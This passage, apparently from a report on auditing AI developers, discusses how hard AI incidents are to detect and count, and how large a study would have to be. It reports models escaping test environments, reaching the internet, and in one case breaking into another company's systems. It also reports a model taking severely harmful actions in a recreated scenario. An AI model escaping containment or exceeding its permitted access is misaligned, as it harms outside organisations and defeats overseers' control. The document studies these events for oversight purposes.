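An auditor who read a small sample of test records would almost certainly have missed the incidents. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs, and six of them involved the three incidents it found. An auditor who read 59 at random would have had about a 1 in 400 chance of picking one of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95 per cent chance. Software can search all the runs, and Anthropic found the three incidents the day after it began looking. An auditor could have asked for the same search months earlier, but would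 first have had to suspect that the models could reach the internet.

An audit of procedures might have found the weak design without examining a model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that its improved monitoring had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". An auditor could have found that gap by asking what would happen if the configuration were wrong.

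The models' behaviour was harder to foresee. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, but its later analysis concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. When Anthropic later recreated such a situation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. A tester using that exercise would have found the problem quickly, but Anthropic had never tested models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality.

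Reviewing Anthropic's own report, as Jurkovic and colleagues did, could not have revealed a connection that the company did not know was open.

The discovery came from Anthropic's search of its own records, not from certification. Anthropic searched them after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems. The fourth incident turned up among the transcripts that Anthropic gathered for METR. METR's agreement gives it access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

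Four incidents at one certified company, Anthropic, do not establish an incident rate. Nobody knows how many Anthropic would have had without the certificate, or how many an uncertified developer has had but missed because it wasn't looking for them.

### Why incidents are hard to count

In mid-July, Anthropic knew of no such incidents. It knew of three by the end of the month and four a few weeks later, although all four had happened by mid-July. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. A researcher comparing developers in June would have counted no incidents for Anthropic. The victims' records would not have corrected that count, because the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed nothing.

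Better logging can make an improving company look worse. Suppose Tarnholt's agent makes 180 wrong refunds a month and staff notice 30. After an audit, the agent makes 120, and better logs help staff notice 90. Recorded errors tripled even though actual errors fell by a third. A company that expects customers to judge it by its recorded incidents also has a reason not to improve its logs.

To test whether an audit reduced incidents, an independent accountant could check the same number of randomly chosen refunds before and after the audit, using the same method. Engineering colleges provided a similar independent check in Gujarat by repeating pollution auditors' measurements. Without those checks, the new auditing system would have seemed to increase pollution, because honest auditors reported higher readings.

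Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, so they miss incidents that nobody noticed or considered newsworthy. Journalists also write more about large companies, which are more likely to have had an audit. Researchers also need to know how many systems are in use to turn a count of incidents into a rate. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* describes a 2025 study for the UN Development Programme that documented 234 public-sector AI systems in Latin America and the Caribbean and found almost no evaluation of them. A low incident count there would therefore be poor evidence that the systems are safe.

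### How large a study would have to be

Suppose 5 per cent of companies without an audit have a serious AI incident each year, and audits reduce this to 3.5 per cent. A researcher wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with only a 5 per cent chance of reporting one if audits do nothing. The number of companies needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0475+0.0338)}{0.015^2} \approx 2{,}800$$

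where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two incident rates. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent and 80 per cent requirements. With 2,800 companies in each group, the researcher would expect 140 incidents without audits and 98 with them. The difference is 42, and chance alone typically moves it by about 15 in either direction. In a study of 100 companies per group, the expected counts would be 5 and 3.5, and nobody could tell such a difference from luck.

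Rarer incidents require far larger groups, even if audits prevent the same share of them.

| Yearly rate without an audit | Yearly rate with an audit | Companies needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 610 |
| 5% | 3.5% | 2,800 |
| 1% | 0.7% | 14,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 148,000 |

These figures assume that everyone follows the plan. If a fifth of the companies chosen for an audit never had one, and 24 per cent of the others had one anyway, as with OSHA's inspections, the number of companies needed would rise from 2,800 to about 9,000. Following fewer companies for several years would help, but less than one might expect, because a company that is careless one year is often careless the next.

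There are far too few frontier developers for a study that directly measures whether audits reduce disasters. Researchers could instead count more frequent events, such as attempts by a model to leave its test environment. They could learn something about disasters from these counts only if the same weaknesses cause both kinds of event.

Small, common errors are much easier to study. If an audit cut Tarnholt's wrong refunds from 1.5 to 1.05 per cent, an accountant could detect the change by checking about 9,800 refunds from before the audit and the same number from after it. Each sample is less than a month's worth of refunds. But Tarnholt might have switched to a better model in the same month, so the study would need other shops for comparison.

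A bank that processes payments for, say, 60 shops with AI refund agents could test whether audits reduce wrong refunds. It could randomly choose 30 shops to be audited this year, leave the other 30 until next year, and pay an accountant to measure wrong refunds at all 60 in the same way. Random selection would prevent the more careful shops from volunteering to go first, and using the accountant's measurements would keep the result from depending on the shops' own logs. Every shop would eventually be audited, so the bank would give up little by delaying half the audits for a year.
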